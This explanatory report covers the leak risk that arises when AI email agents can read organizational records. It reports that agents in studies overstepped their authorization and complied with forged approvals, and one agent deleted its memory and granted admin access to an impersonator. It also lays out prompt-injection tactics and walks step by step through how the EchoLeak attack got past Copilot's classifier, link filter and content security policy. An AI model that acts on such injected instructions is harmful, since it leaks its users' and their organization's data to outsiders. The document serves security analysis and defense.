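# Organizational Records as a Leak Risk for AI Email Agents

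## What email agents are given to read

An email agent is an AI system that reads a person's mail and can answer questions about it, draft replies or act on it. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer one in some form, usually as part of a general assistant that also opens files, calendars and chats. The agent runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. Its training covers contracts in general, but not a particular company's contracts or who in that company may ask to see them. Vendors supply this information by connecting the model to the company's records. An attacker can send an email that exploits this connection to leak those records.

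### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman emails a purchasing manager to say that she has taken over a supplier's account and to ask for a copy of the current price agreement. The manager asks her email agent to draft a reply.

Microsoft's architecture guide for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, divides a request like this into four steps. First, the user types a prompt. Second, Copilot searches the organization's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt. This step is generally called retrieval, though Microsoft calls it grounding. Third, Copilot sends the enlarged prompt to the language model. Fourth, the model's answer returns to the app, where the manager sees a draft.

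Most of the processing happens in the second step. Google's *Workspace Intelligence*, a white paper on the equivalent system behind Gmail and Google Docs, describes software that first works out what the request is about and then plans a search across emails, documents, chats and calendar entries. If the first search finds too little, the system can run more searches without asking the user. It matches by meaning as well as by keyword, so a search for third-quarter revenue projections can turn up a file called "Fall Financial Estimates". A ranking stage then scores the results, compresses them and passes them to the model. Google says the system cannot fetch everything, because that would overflow the model's input and keep the user waiting.

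An ordinary request therefore uses only a small part of what the company has stored. The agent's reach, meaning everything it can retrieve while handling one request, is far larger. To answer the purchasing manager, the agent might use the supplier's last few emails and the agreement itself, but its reach includes her whole mailbox and whatever else her account can open. That difference hardly matters as long as she alone controls what the agent searches for.

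### Three kinds of records

The organizational records are those that bear on who is writing and with what authority: the org chart, the staff directory and the correspondence archive.

The staff directory lists the people in an organization with their names, addresses and job titles. The org chart adds who reports to whom. Software often provides both in one place. According to Microsoft's reference for a directory tool now in preview, an agent can use the tool to look up any user's profile, manager and direct reports, and to search a list of everyone in the organization. By repeating these lookups, an agent can trace the reporting line up or down from any person.

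The correspondence archive is the store of past messages, including who wrote to whom and when. An agent that searches it gets these details as well as the message text. In ChatGPT, for example, a search returns the subject, sender, recipients, timestamps and full text, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*. The archive is by far the largest of the three, and it grows quickly. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, put the weekly addition across all of Microsoft 365 at 90 billion emails and 15 billion messages in Teams, the company's chat and meeting service. The archive is also the least orderly, because it mixes price negotiations with sick notes and lunch plans, none of which were written to be searched.

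The agent can use these records to estimate a sender's standing, which is her entitlement to ask for a particular thing given her role and her relationship with the user. The woman from the supplier appears in no staff directory, so the agent has to rely on the archive to see whether she has written before or whether her predecessor announced a handover. If the message had come from someone claiming to be the finance director, the agent would look first at the directory and the org chart.

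### Work IQ and its competitors

Copilot is the fullest current example of an agent with such records behind it. A layer called Work IQ supplies it with information about a user's work. Patton (2026), writing for Microsoft in *A closer look at Work IQ*, explains that this layer draws on Outlook mail, Teams meetings and chats, and files in the company's document stores, and connects to sales and other business systems. From these sources it builds a second layer, which models whom people work with and for, how often they collaborate, how fast they communicate, what skills they have and which projects matter. An account of the system's use inside Microsoft also lists the structure of email threads and signals about the context in which people collaborate.

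The second layer consists of patterns that nobody wrote down but that software can derive from the email traffic. For example, software can detect that the finance director answers one outside lawyer within minutes and everyone else within days, even though no single message states this. This layer belongs with the correspondence archive because it largely comes from there, but it condenses years of mail into something an agent can consult instantly.

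Giving agents access to these records became easier during 2026. Naveen Jangir, an architect at Microsoft, recalls that developers used to go "connector by connector", getting separate consent for the mailbox, the calendar and each document library, so the agent usually had access to only some of the records. Now one connection to Work IQ gives the agent mail, calendar, meetings and files. Microsoft's *Work IQ* (2026) announced in June that the service was generally available to agents of any make, through ten generic tools that can read mail, calendars, files, people, chats and sites, and can also act on them. According to a Microsoft support page, Work IQ is on by default for users with a Copilot license, who can turn it off with a button in the chat window.

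Microsoft's main safeguard is permission. Work IQ returns only what the user could already open, and Jangir adds that an agent with its own identity usually sees less than a person does, because it gets only what someone has explicitly shared with it. A policy engine also checks each request made through the new tools, and administrators can write rules for it that restrict sensitive data or outside communication. Both safeguards limit the agent, but the permission rule was designed to stop one employee from reading another's files. If an outsider gets the agent to act for him, the agent still uses the employee's permissions, so the rule allows any lookup the employee could have made.

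Google announced a similar system in April (Kim, *Introducing Workspace Intelligence*, 2026). It takes in a user's projects, collaborators and past communication patterns, and turns scattered emails, chats and files into a knowledge graph, a map of how people and documents connect. It can draw on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, and administrators choose which of these it may use (Google, *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls*, 2026). In a guide, Google promises drafts that suit the user's working relationship with the recipient, whether an executive or a peer, which is hard to do without some record of rank.

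OpenAI's and Anthropic's products can reach the same kinds of records through connections to Microsoft's services. The ChatGPT app for Outlook searches the mailbox, work directory and saved contacts, and it can send mail if the organization's settings and permissions allow. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a separate plugin that answers questions about the organization from whatever sources the user has available. Anthropic's connector for its model Claude can search mail, calendars and Teams chats. It also asks for permission to read the basic profiles of all users in the organization because, according to Anthropic's security guide, it needs them to find free meeting times. The connector fetches material on demand and does not cache file content.

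Anthropic is fairly cautious about letting Claude send email. According to its current documentation, administrators of work accounts decide whether Claude can change or send anything. If they allow it, Anthropic's security guide lists further limits: users cannot give blanket approval for sending mail, Claude cannot attach files, and each message carries a header that marks it as the work of an agent. Even so, agents that can read the directory, search years of correspondence and send messages are now ordinary products, and agents that need less prompting have appeared in the second half of 2026. In November Microsoft began giving early-access customers Autopilot, which Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) presents as an agent that keeps working after its user has switched off the laptop.

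### How a message becomes an instruction

At the third step of the purchasing manager's request, the model receives one long input text containing her instruction to draft a reply, the stranger's message, and the records that retrieval added.

Attackers can exploit an email agent's reading of incoming mail through prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no account with the company and no access to the agent. He puts the text in an email to an employee and waits for the agent to read it.

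Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, traces the weakness to the same quality that makes these models useful: they follow instructions in ordinary language. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that they cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source, because everything ends up in a single sequence of tokens. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the same diagnosis in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director there. His example is a recruiter's system that scores job applications. The recruiter instructs the model to judge the CV, which is supposed to be data. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve him, the model may follow that sentence instead of assessing it.

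Willison and David C differ over how useful it is to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, the attack Willison named it after. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. Both attacks mix trusted and untrusted text. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. Programmers can pass the command and the data to the database separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, "only ever 'next token'", so he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

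Developers can make attacks less likely to work by marking outside text as data, training models to put the user's instructions ahead of anything that merely looks like an instruction, or running a detector over incoming mail. In David C's view, none of these measures can rule out an attack, because they all impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He would have designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real authority that a stranger can talk into using on the stranger's behalf. They should then limit the damage that confusion can do, above all with safeguards outside the model that work the same way every time.

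### Three conditions for data theft

A confused agent may only write a bad draft, but it causes a leak if it lets data out. Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of an organization, and an exit channel is any route by which data the agent has read can leave. Sending an email is the obvious one, but Willison considers the possibilities almost limitless. They include a request to a web service, an image that the app loads from elsewhere, and a link that the user clicks.

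Only some of these routes need the victim's help. A zero-click attack requires no action on the hostile message. The victim never opens a link or an attachment in it and may never read it, because the attack works through normal use of the assistant. With an agent that works in the background, normal use may mean only leaving it switched on. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison (2025) reported its fix in June of that year in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The long-standing advice not to click on strange links is of little use against such attacks.

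Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. Willison argues that when all three hold, an attacker can easily get the agent to fetch private data and send it to them. How easily depends on the model and its defenses, and both have changed since he wrote in 2025. The structure of the argument has held up better, and it is useful in practice because removing any one condition stops the theft. Vendors have mostly worked on the third. Willison counted fourteen cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and others between April 2023 and February 2025. He found that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the particular route by which data got out.

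An email agent meets the second condition, exposure to untrusted text, because anyone who has an employee's address can send it a message. A mailbox that accepted mail only from trusted people would be useless for much of business. Even a very limited agent also meets the first condition, access to private data, because a mailbox is private data. Organizational records increase this existing danger by giving the agent more private data. An agent that can read the directory, the org chart and a long archive can leak more in response to one bad request than an agent that sees a single message.

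The records may also make the bad request less likely to succeed, if knowing who normally writes to the purchasing manager, and about what, makes an agent harder to fool. But they are most useful when a stranger asks for something, which is also when the stranger's text is in the model's input. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Applied strictly, the rule would take away the agent's access to the directory and the archive when it opened the supplier's email, leaving it to judge the woman's request only by what she says about herself. Do the records that help an agent judge a sender also make it a more serious leak risk, and if so, how much exposure is the better judgment worth?

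## How organizational records help an agent judge a request

Suppose the purchasing manager gets another email, under the name of her company's finance director, asking for the current supplier list, with contacts and agreed prices, by the end of the day. She has told her agent to handle routine requests from colleagues while she is in meetings, so the agent must decide whether to send the list, refuse, or wait and ask her.

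The request may well be genuine, since finance directors need supplier lists. But a competitor would also want the list, and so would a fraudster who plans to bill the company in a supplier's name. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, 2023) describes Cisco's detector for business email fraud and cites an FBI list of five types, one of which is data theft by someone posing as an executive.

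### What each record adds

An email from someone claiming to be the finance director gives the agent only a name, an address and a plausible request. The agent can check the staff directory to see whether the company has a finance director by that name and whether the address belongs to him. This is enough to catch an invented executive, or a real executive's name used with someone else's address.

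The org chart and the job titles in the directory help an agent judge whether a request fits the sender's role. An email asking about supplier spending is normal from a finance director but would need some explaining from the head of marketing. Agents already seem to reason like this. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in mock workplaces and planted hostile content in the files, emails and web pages they worked with. An email in the treasurer's name got an agent to leak data, but one in the name of the chief financial officer, who ranks higher, failed. Wei and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to whether a particular person would plausibly make a particular request than to that person's rank. If so, the org chart is less useful than a record of what people do.

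The correspondence archive is the best record for judging a request. The finance director's request to the purchasing manager is ordinary if the two spent last week discussing a review of suppliers, but odd if he has only ever asked her for quarterly totals, and always through his deputy.

None of this proves that the finance director sent the message. An attacker can find his name on the company's website and would choose it because the role fits. A long correspondence shows that the two people know each other, but someone who has taken over his account can write from his address and reply in existing threads.

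Even so, an agent without any records is much worse off, as a live case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) illustrates. On the chat service Discord, a researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already talked, the agent noticed that the account ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. There it accepted the name and, at the researcher's request, deleted its memory files and handed over administrator access. One partial remedy in the paper is to write the owner's permanent account ID into the agent's instructions, which gives the agent a minimal staff directory that lists only its owner.

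### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Whether the agent should send the list depends on more than who is asking. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, breaks the question into parts. According to the theory, an information flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it occurs in, and each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend this from disclosing information to anything an agent does because of what it has read. Applied to the supplier list, the parameters look like this:

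| Parameter | In the example | What the agent can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Sender: who makes the request | Apparently the finance director | His name, title and address in the directory |
| Receiver: who gets the result | Whoever reads mail at the reply address | Whether that address matches the directory |
| Subject: whose information it is | The suppliers, and the company itself | Any promise of confidentiality in past mail with a supplier |
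| Information type: what the agent would hand over | Names, contacts and agreed prices | Whether he has received such lists before |
| Transmission principle: the condition that permits the flow | Company business, within what the manager has allowed her agent to do | Her instructions and how she has treated similar requests |

A change in any one row can make an otherwise proper information flow improper. For example, the finance director may be entitled to receive the list at his work address but not at a private one. He may also be entitled to the contacts but not to prices that a supplier gave the purchasing team in confidence.

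Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that many prompt injections work by supplying a false value for one of the parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Someone posing as the finance director falsifies the sender, while a stranger who writes under his own name but claims that the finance director has approved the request falsifies the transmission principle. Records help against both because the agent can compare the claim with something the attacker did not write.

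Organizational records are less useful when the attacker relies on argument. Even with all five values right, the agent still has to judge whether sending the list serves the manager's interests and is fair to the suppliers, and an attacker can try to sway that judgment by describing the harm a delay would do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried such attacks on GPT-5.2 and succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios, though some of the successful emails also included a false claim of consent. The same approach rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

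### Judging from the message alone

Two detectors without access to organizational records performed close to chance at identifying emails with false claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for prompt injection, on 8,400 business emails. The emails came in pairs that differed in a single clause, which either claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act or said something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. The two versions had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hostile email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The emails' wording gave the detectors little to detect, since a false claim of authority can use the same words as a true one.

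Language models do better than this on crude attacks. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave email agents only the sender, subject, body and links of each message. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, detected every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. Tan and colleagues then had one model write new phishing emails from a set of instructions while a second model repeatedly revised those instructions based on each agent's responses. They distilled what worked into one general set of instructions and tested the resulting emails on nine agents not used in the tuning. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of the attacks and complied with more than 45%.

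The other five did far better, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email when Tan and colleagues tested it against the attacks tuned on each of the original six models. So a good model can resist many attacks without any records. The detection figures also make some agents look easier to fool than they were, because an agent got credit only if it reported, archived or ignored the email or unsubscribed from it. An agent that wrote back to ask for confirmation would have been counted as missing the attack. The compliance figures do not have this problem, but they cover actions the agents chose and replies they drafted, and nothing left a real mailbox.

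Across 180 trials, emails that posed as the continuation of earlier work were more likely to escape detection (a correlation of 0.24), while those that relied on authority or urgency were less likely to (−0.15 and −0.20). When Tan and colleagues replaced the appeal to earlier work with appeals to authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every attack. In the supplier-list example, then, an email that invokes authority is probably less dangerous than one that mentions last week's supplier review as if both sides remembered it. An agent could check the archive to see whether that review took place. The agents in this study had no archive, so it is unknown how many of the attacks such a check would have stopped.

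### What past exchanges add

The most direct evidence that history improves an agent's judgment comes from another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. They built 300 scenarios in email, coding, project management and finance. Each began with the user allowing the agent to handle a certain kind of request from a particular person, without saying what the permission excluded. That person then made one to ten legitimate requests in one condition and none in the other. Finally, the same person asked for something outside the permission. In 129 scenarios, this last request was serious, such as destroying something, impersonating someone or sending data out.

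All three models carried out fewer out-of-scope requests when they had the history. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models still carried out 93.0% to 94.0% of legitimate requests, compared with 91.6% to 95.0% without the history, so they were not simply refusing more requests of every kind.

A plausible explanation is that users delegate in loose language, and a few examples clarify what they meant. If the finance director has asked the purchasing manager's agent for invoice totals five times, a request for the whole supplier list with prices stands out. Without examples, an agent tends to interpret the permission broadly. The result supports giving an agent relevant past exchanges. But the history in this experiment was already in the conversation, so the experiment did not test whether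 an agent would find it by itself in an archive of 50,000 messages. The person making the requests was also always who they claimed to be.

Conventional fraud detectors have used past correspondence for years. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a short, polite note asking whether the recipient is free to help with something, which nobody could identify as fraud or harmless from the text alone. Cisco's system therefore keeps a "Mail Graph", a model of who normally writes to whom, for each user, each company and all customers together. One detector looks for senders who rarely or never write to the recipient or the company. Another looks for frequent contact, which is a strong sign that an email is harmless. Both consider how many emails the two sides have exchanged and how those are spread over time, so contact on many different days counts for more than a burst on one. The system has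 more than 90 detectors in all, and a simple statistical model weighs their results together.

Correspondence history is valuable because fraud is so rare. Brabec and colleagues estimate that between one email in 10,000 and one in 100,000 is an attack of this kind. At the higher of those rates, a detector that wrongly flags one genuine email in 1,000 raises about ten false alarms for each attack, even if it catches every attack. Evidence that clears genuine mail is therefore nearly as useful as evidence against hostile mail. How much the Mail Graph improves accuracy is not public. The gains Brabec and colleagues report come from a method of updating the weights on all the detectors, and they give no separate figure for correspondence history.

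Some detectors use archived email to help judge who wrote a message. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) reviews systems that build a profile of each sender from past emails and compare new messages with it. A message from the finance director's account that does not resemble his other mail would then look suspicious even though the address is right. Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita (2026), in *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures*, instead have a language model judge incoming mail against a profile of the recipient's duties, access rights, approval procedures and contacts. Their design resembles an email agent with access to organizational records, but they have tested it only in a preliminary experiment on protecting university faculty.

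### Approvals that nobody gave

An attacker can also invent the history. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails intended to make an email agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, send a message its user had not authorized. The attacking model had access to the agent's standing instructions. It had three independent runs for each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per run and feedback after each failure.

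The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Emails from the original collection, which the attacker had not refined, succeeded in 0.67%. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Without adjustment, the best emails also succeeded in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user. In one scenario, the agent recognized the original email as a prompt injection because its author only claimed that someone had given permission. When the permission instead appeared to come from the user, the agent treated it as her instruction. In the supplier-list case, the finance director's email might contain a forged reply in which the purchasing manager tells him that her agent will send the list.

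An agent could check this claim against the archive, since a message she really sent should be in her sent mail. The study's agents had no archive in which to look for the forged messages, so nobody knows how far such a check would have lowered the 96.7%. A lookup would not settle every case, because she might have given her approval by phone or deleted the message. An agent that rejected every approval it could not find would reject some real ones.

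The agent would also have to search competently. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 tasks in a synthetic mailbox. The best configuration, which used the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its calls to the mailbox software ran without an error. A search can run without an error and still return the wrong messages. Newer models may well be better at this, but if an agent looks in the wrong folder and finds no approval, one may still exist elsewhere.

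### When two requests look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a more general argument that no agent can get every such case right. In one situation, the finance director wants the list and should have it. In another, an attacker has produced exactly the same evidence: the same message, history and results from every check the agent can make. The agent's input is identical in both, so it must send the list with the same probability, *p*. It then carries out a share *p* of the attacks and blocks a share 1 − *p* of the genuine requests. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The same limit applies to a more intelligent model, because it would be working from the same input.

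Suppose 1,000 requests of this kind arrive over several years, 990 genuine and 10 hostile, and the agent cannot tell them apart. If it sends the list nine times out of ten, it complies with 9 hostile requests and refuses 99 genuine ones. If it sends the list half the time, it complies with 5 hostile requests and refuses 495 genuine ones. If it never sends the list, it stops every attack but is useless to the finance director.

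A record helps the agent judge requests only to the extent that what it shows differs between genuine and hostile ones. The directory doesn't help here, because all 1,000 emails bear the name of a real finance director and the lookup gives the same answer every time. The archive may do better. Suppose 800 of the genuine requests and none of the hostile ones continue a conversation the agent can find there. The agent can safely grant those 800. It still can't tell which of the other 200 are genuine, but if it refuses them all, it blocks 190 genuine requests instead of 990 and still carries out no attacks. However, if the attackers have taken over the finance director's account and write in his existing threads, their 10 requests are among those the agent grants, and all 10 succeed.

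Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the argument applies only where two such indistinguishable situations exist, and they do not prove that every deployment has them. They expect the problem to become more common as agents act with less supervision, but a reliable way to check the request can remove it in a particular case.

The simplest check is to ask someone. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) describes a defense against attackers who impersonate people or forge forwarded consent. The agent disregards any forwarded consent, writes to the person whose data is at stake, and shares nothing until that person agrees from an authenticated account. The purchasing manager's agent could similarly write to the finance director at the address in the directory. The directory is more useful here than as evidence of identity, because it supplies an address that the attacker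 did not choose. If the attacker also controls that account, the agent needs another way to reach the director, such as having the manager phone him.

Agents that ask first also appear to overstep less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four recent models through 286 tasks in a range of settings, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 14.0% when they had consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% when they had not. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user was always available and scripted to refuse anything out of bounds, whereas a busy manager may approve requests without checking them.

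### Records that favor the attacker

Organizational records can also make an agent too trusting. In one test, Wei and colleagues took eight cases set in the same mock workplace, planted five secrets in each and counted how many Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked. When the workplace files named the agent's colleagues and the hostile emails came from matching names, it leaked all 40. When the files gave only job titles, it leaked 19. Wei and colleagues think the matching names were a large part of why the agent trusted the emails. The match was worthless as evidence because the attacker had chosen the names to fit.

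Takeovers of real accounts are even harder to detect, because every record then supports the attacker. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated email traffic at the energy company Enron, with language models playing the employees. Each model was given its role, its past exchanges and a warning about phishing, and an attacker controlled some of the accounts. Recipients told hostile mail from legitimate mail with an AUC of 0.812 when the attacker wrote to random colleagues, 0.563 when the mail came from a manager to a direct report, and 0.463, slightly worse than chance, when it came from a manager two levels up. The models stood in for human employees, so the figures may not carry over to an email agent. But the recipients had much of the information that organizational records would supply, and they still did worse when the mail came from a manager.

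An attacker without a stolen account can try to build his own history with the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whose experiment gives the best evidence for using past exchanges, warn that someone who shapes the early exchanges can shift what the agent treats as normal and then ask for more. Brabec and colleagues note that human fraudsters already do this by exchanging several friendly emails with a victim before making the real request. In a related result from ClawSafety, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a sample of eight finance cases succeeded 50.0% of the time in conversations of 10 turns and 77.5% in conversations of 64. Wei and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the team's habits and relationships during the longer conversations, which made it more likely to follow instructions from sources it trusted.

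History made agents more careful in one experiment but not in the other because the two tested different situations. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the final request broke with everything the person had asked for before, so it stood out from the history. In ClawSafety, the hostile content looked like part of the work in progress, and the history made it more believable. An impostor who wants the supplier list would therefore do well to start with small requests, asking for one supplier's address and, a few weeks later, about payment terms. Cisco's preference for contact spread over many days slows this approach but does not prevent it.

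## How EchoLeak turned one email into a leak

In early 2025, an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data by sending an employee a single email, which the employee didn't have to open. Aim Labs, the research team at the startup Aim Security, discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Itay Ravia's disclosure for Aim Labs is the fullest account of the attack. Microsoft has published much less, but its catalogue entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks the flaw as confirmed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later divided the attack into stages and matched them to the safeguards that failed. Reddy and Gujral worked only from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so they add no independent evidence that it worked. Most of the technical detail therefore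 comes from Aim Labs, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks.

### From the inbox to the answer

Suppose the purchasing manager was using Copilot at that time and received an email from a stranger, who could write from any address. The message was plain text, with no malware for a conventional mail filter to catch.

Microsoft had a classifier meant to recognize prompt injections and keep them from the language model, but it did not flag Aim Labs' email. Ravia explains that there are few good examples of real attacks to train such classifiers on, while an attack can take almost any subject, tone or language. Business mail is also full of instructions, and a classifier that sees only the text has little basis for telling an instruction to an employee from one to her AI assistant. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, Prompt Guard had similar difficulty with false claims of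 authority.

The email then had no effect until the manager asked Copilot a question. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack began when the user asked about a subject the email also covered, which agrees with Aim Labs' account. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. The attacker could not know what the manager would ask, but in Aim Labs' tests, Copilot retrieved the hostile email for questions on various subjects, though Ravia gives no success rate.

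Retrieval put the stranger's email into the model's input alongside the company's own documents and messages, and nothing at this stage kept them apart. Reddy and Gujral consider this a failure in itself because it violated least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should get only the access it needs.

The model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into a web address in its answer. When a browser requests such an address, whoever controls the server can read the information.

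Microsoft had anticipated this too, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user saw them. The filter missed some kinds of links, and Aim Labs got one through, but the manager still had to click it. Aim Labs also got an image past the filter, which required no click because browsers load images automatically when they display a page.

The last barrier was the Copilot page's content security policy, which listed the addresses from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but some Microsoft services on it could pass a request on to other addresses. One of these services worked only if the user had accepted an invitation from the attacker, but another required no action from the user. When Copilot displayed its answer, the browser requested the image, which sent the data out of the company.

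The manager would have had little reason to suspect anything. Copilot can name the sources behind an answer, but Aim Labs could make it leave out the hostile email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Ravia emphasized how it differed from earlier attacks, which either needed the user to point the assistant at hostile material or tightly restricted what the attacker could take. Both descriptions are fair, because stealing data through a web address was a familiar technique, but Aim Labs had made it work without a click, in a widely used product, despite several safeguards built to prevent it.

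### What the attacker could take

According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's input, including the whole conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organization. Goldman says the hostile email made Copilot search internal files, and Reddy and Gujral describe it similarly. Aim Labs' own claim is narrower and covers only data already in the model's input.

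If the manager asked Copilot about a supplier's payment terms, the attacker could get the terms, any emails Copilot retrieved with them, and anything she had discussed earlier in the same conversation. Her other files were safe unless a question led Copilot to retrieve them. The hostile email stayed in her mailbox, though, so a later question on another subject could presumably have exposed other data.

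An agent that runs further searches on its own, like Google's, does not have this limit. Its input grows as it works, and hostile text already in it can influence what the agent looks up next. An attack on such an agent may expose nearly everything the agent can access, while EchoLeak's exposure was closer to the results of one lookup.

### Why permissions did not help

Only the organization's employees could use Copilot, and according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, it limited each of them to their own data. EchoLeak broke neither rule. The manager was logged in, asked her own question and received an answer based on documents she could open. A check at any of these steps would have found nothing wrong, because permissions depend on which account makes a request, and every request came from hers.

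Permissions limited the damage, since the stranger could not reach files that the manager could not open. But they protect people least when their work requires the widest access. An attack through the finance director's Copilot could have exposed far more than one through a junior clerk's. Permissions also do little to protect records that everyone in a company can open, which often include the staff directory.

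### LLM scope violation

Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which an attacker's instructions arrive in untrusted input and make the model use trusted data elsewhere in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted input was the stranger's email and the trusted data came from inside the company. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged program to open files for it. David C describes the same weakness when he calls a language model a confusable deputy.

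Ravia introduced the term "scope violation" because he considers prompt injection too broad a category to build defenses on. He compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. Singling out one type, the stack overflow, let engineers develop a specific protection against it. Similarly, a defense against scope violations could check for text from outside the organization that makes the model use internal data, without having to determine whether an email's wording is hostile. Ravia considers such text the clearest warning sign in Aim Labs' own email.

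Goldman defines the term differently, as tricking a model into accessing or exposing data beyond what it is authorized or intended to handle. That definition obscures why EchoLeak was hard to stop, because Copilot was authorized to read everything it read and only the stranger who sent the email lacked authorization.

Ravia's principle is that an email from outside the organization should not be able to relate to privileged data from inside it. Taken literally, this is as strict as the rule David C passes on, and the agent could not use the price agreement to answer the supplier's new representative. Ravia's definition mentions the user's consent, which leaves room for such a reply, but the manager's consent is vague because she asked for a reply to the representative without saying that the representative may have the agreement.

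Whether an outside sender may receive internal data depends on their standing, which organizational records help establish. A scope-violation detector could flag that an outside email is drawing on internal data, but it would still need a way to distinguish a legitimate request from an attempted theft.

### Timeline, severity and known victims

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a catalogue number for it on 9 April and attempted a fix that month. It found further problems in May and, according to Reddy and Gujral, deployed the full fix the same month. Aim Security and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

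Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw like this. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

Aim's publications appear to conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves in the meantime. Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* attributes the vulnerability to Copilot's default configuration and says organizations can set Copilot to ignore outside email. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options. If so, both statements may be true, because the setting arrived too late to help against EchoLeak.

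Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both used the CVSS 3.1 scoring system and gave the same assessment on most of its components. They agreed that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or any action by the user, and could cause a serious loss of confidentiality without making the service unavailable.

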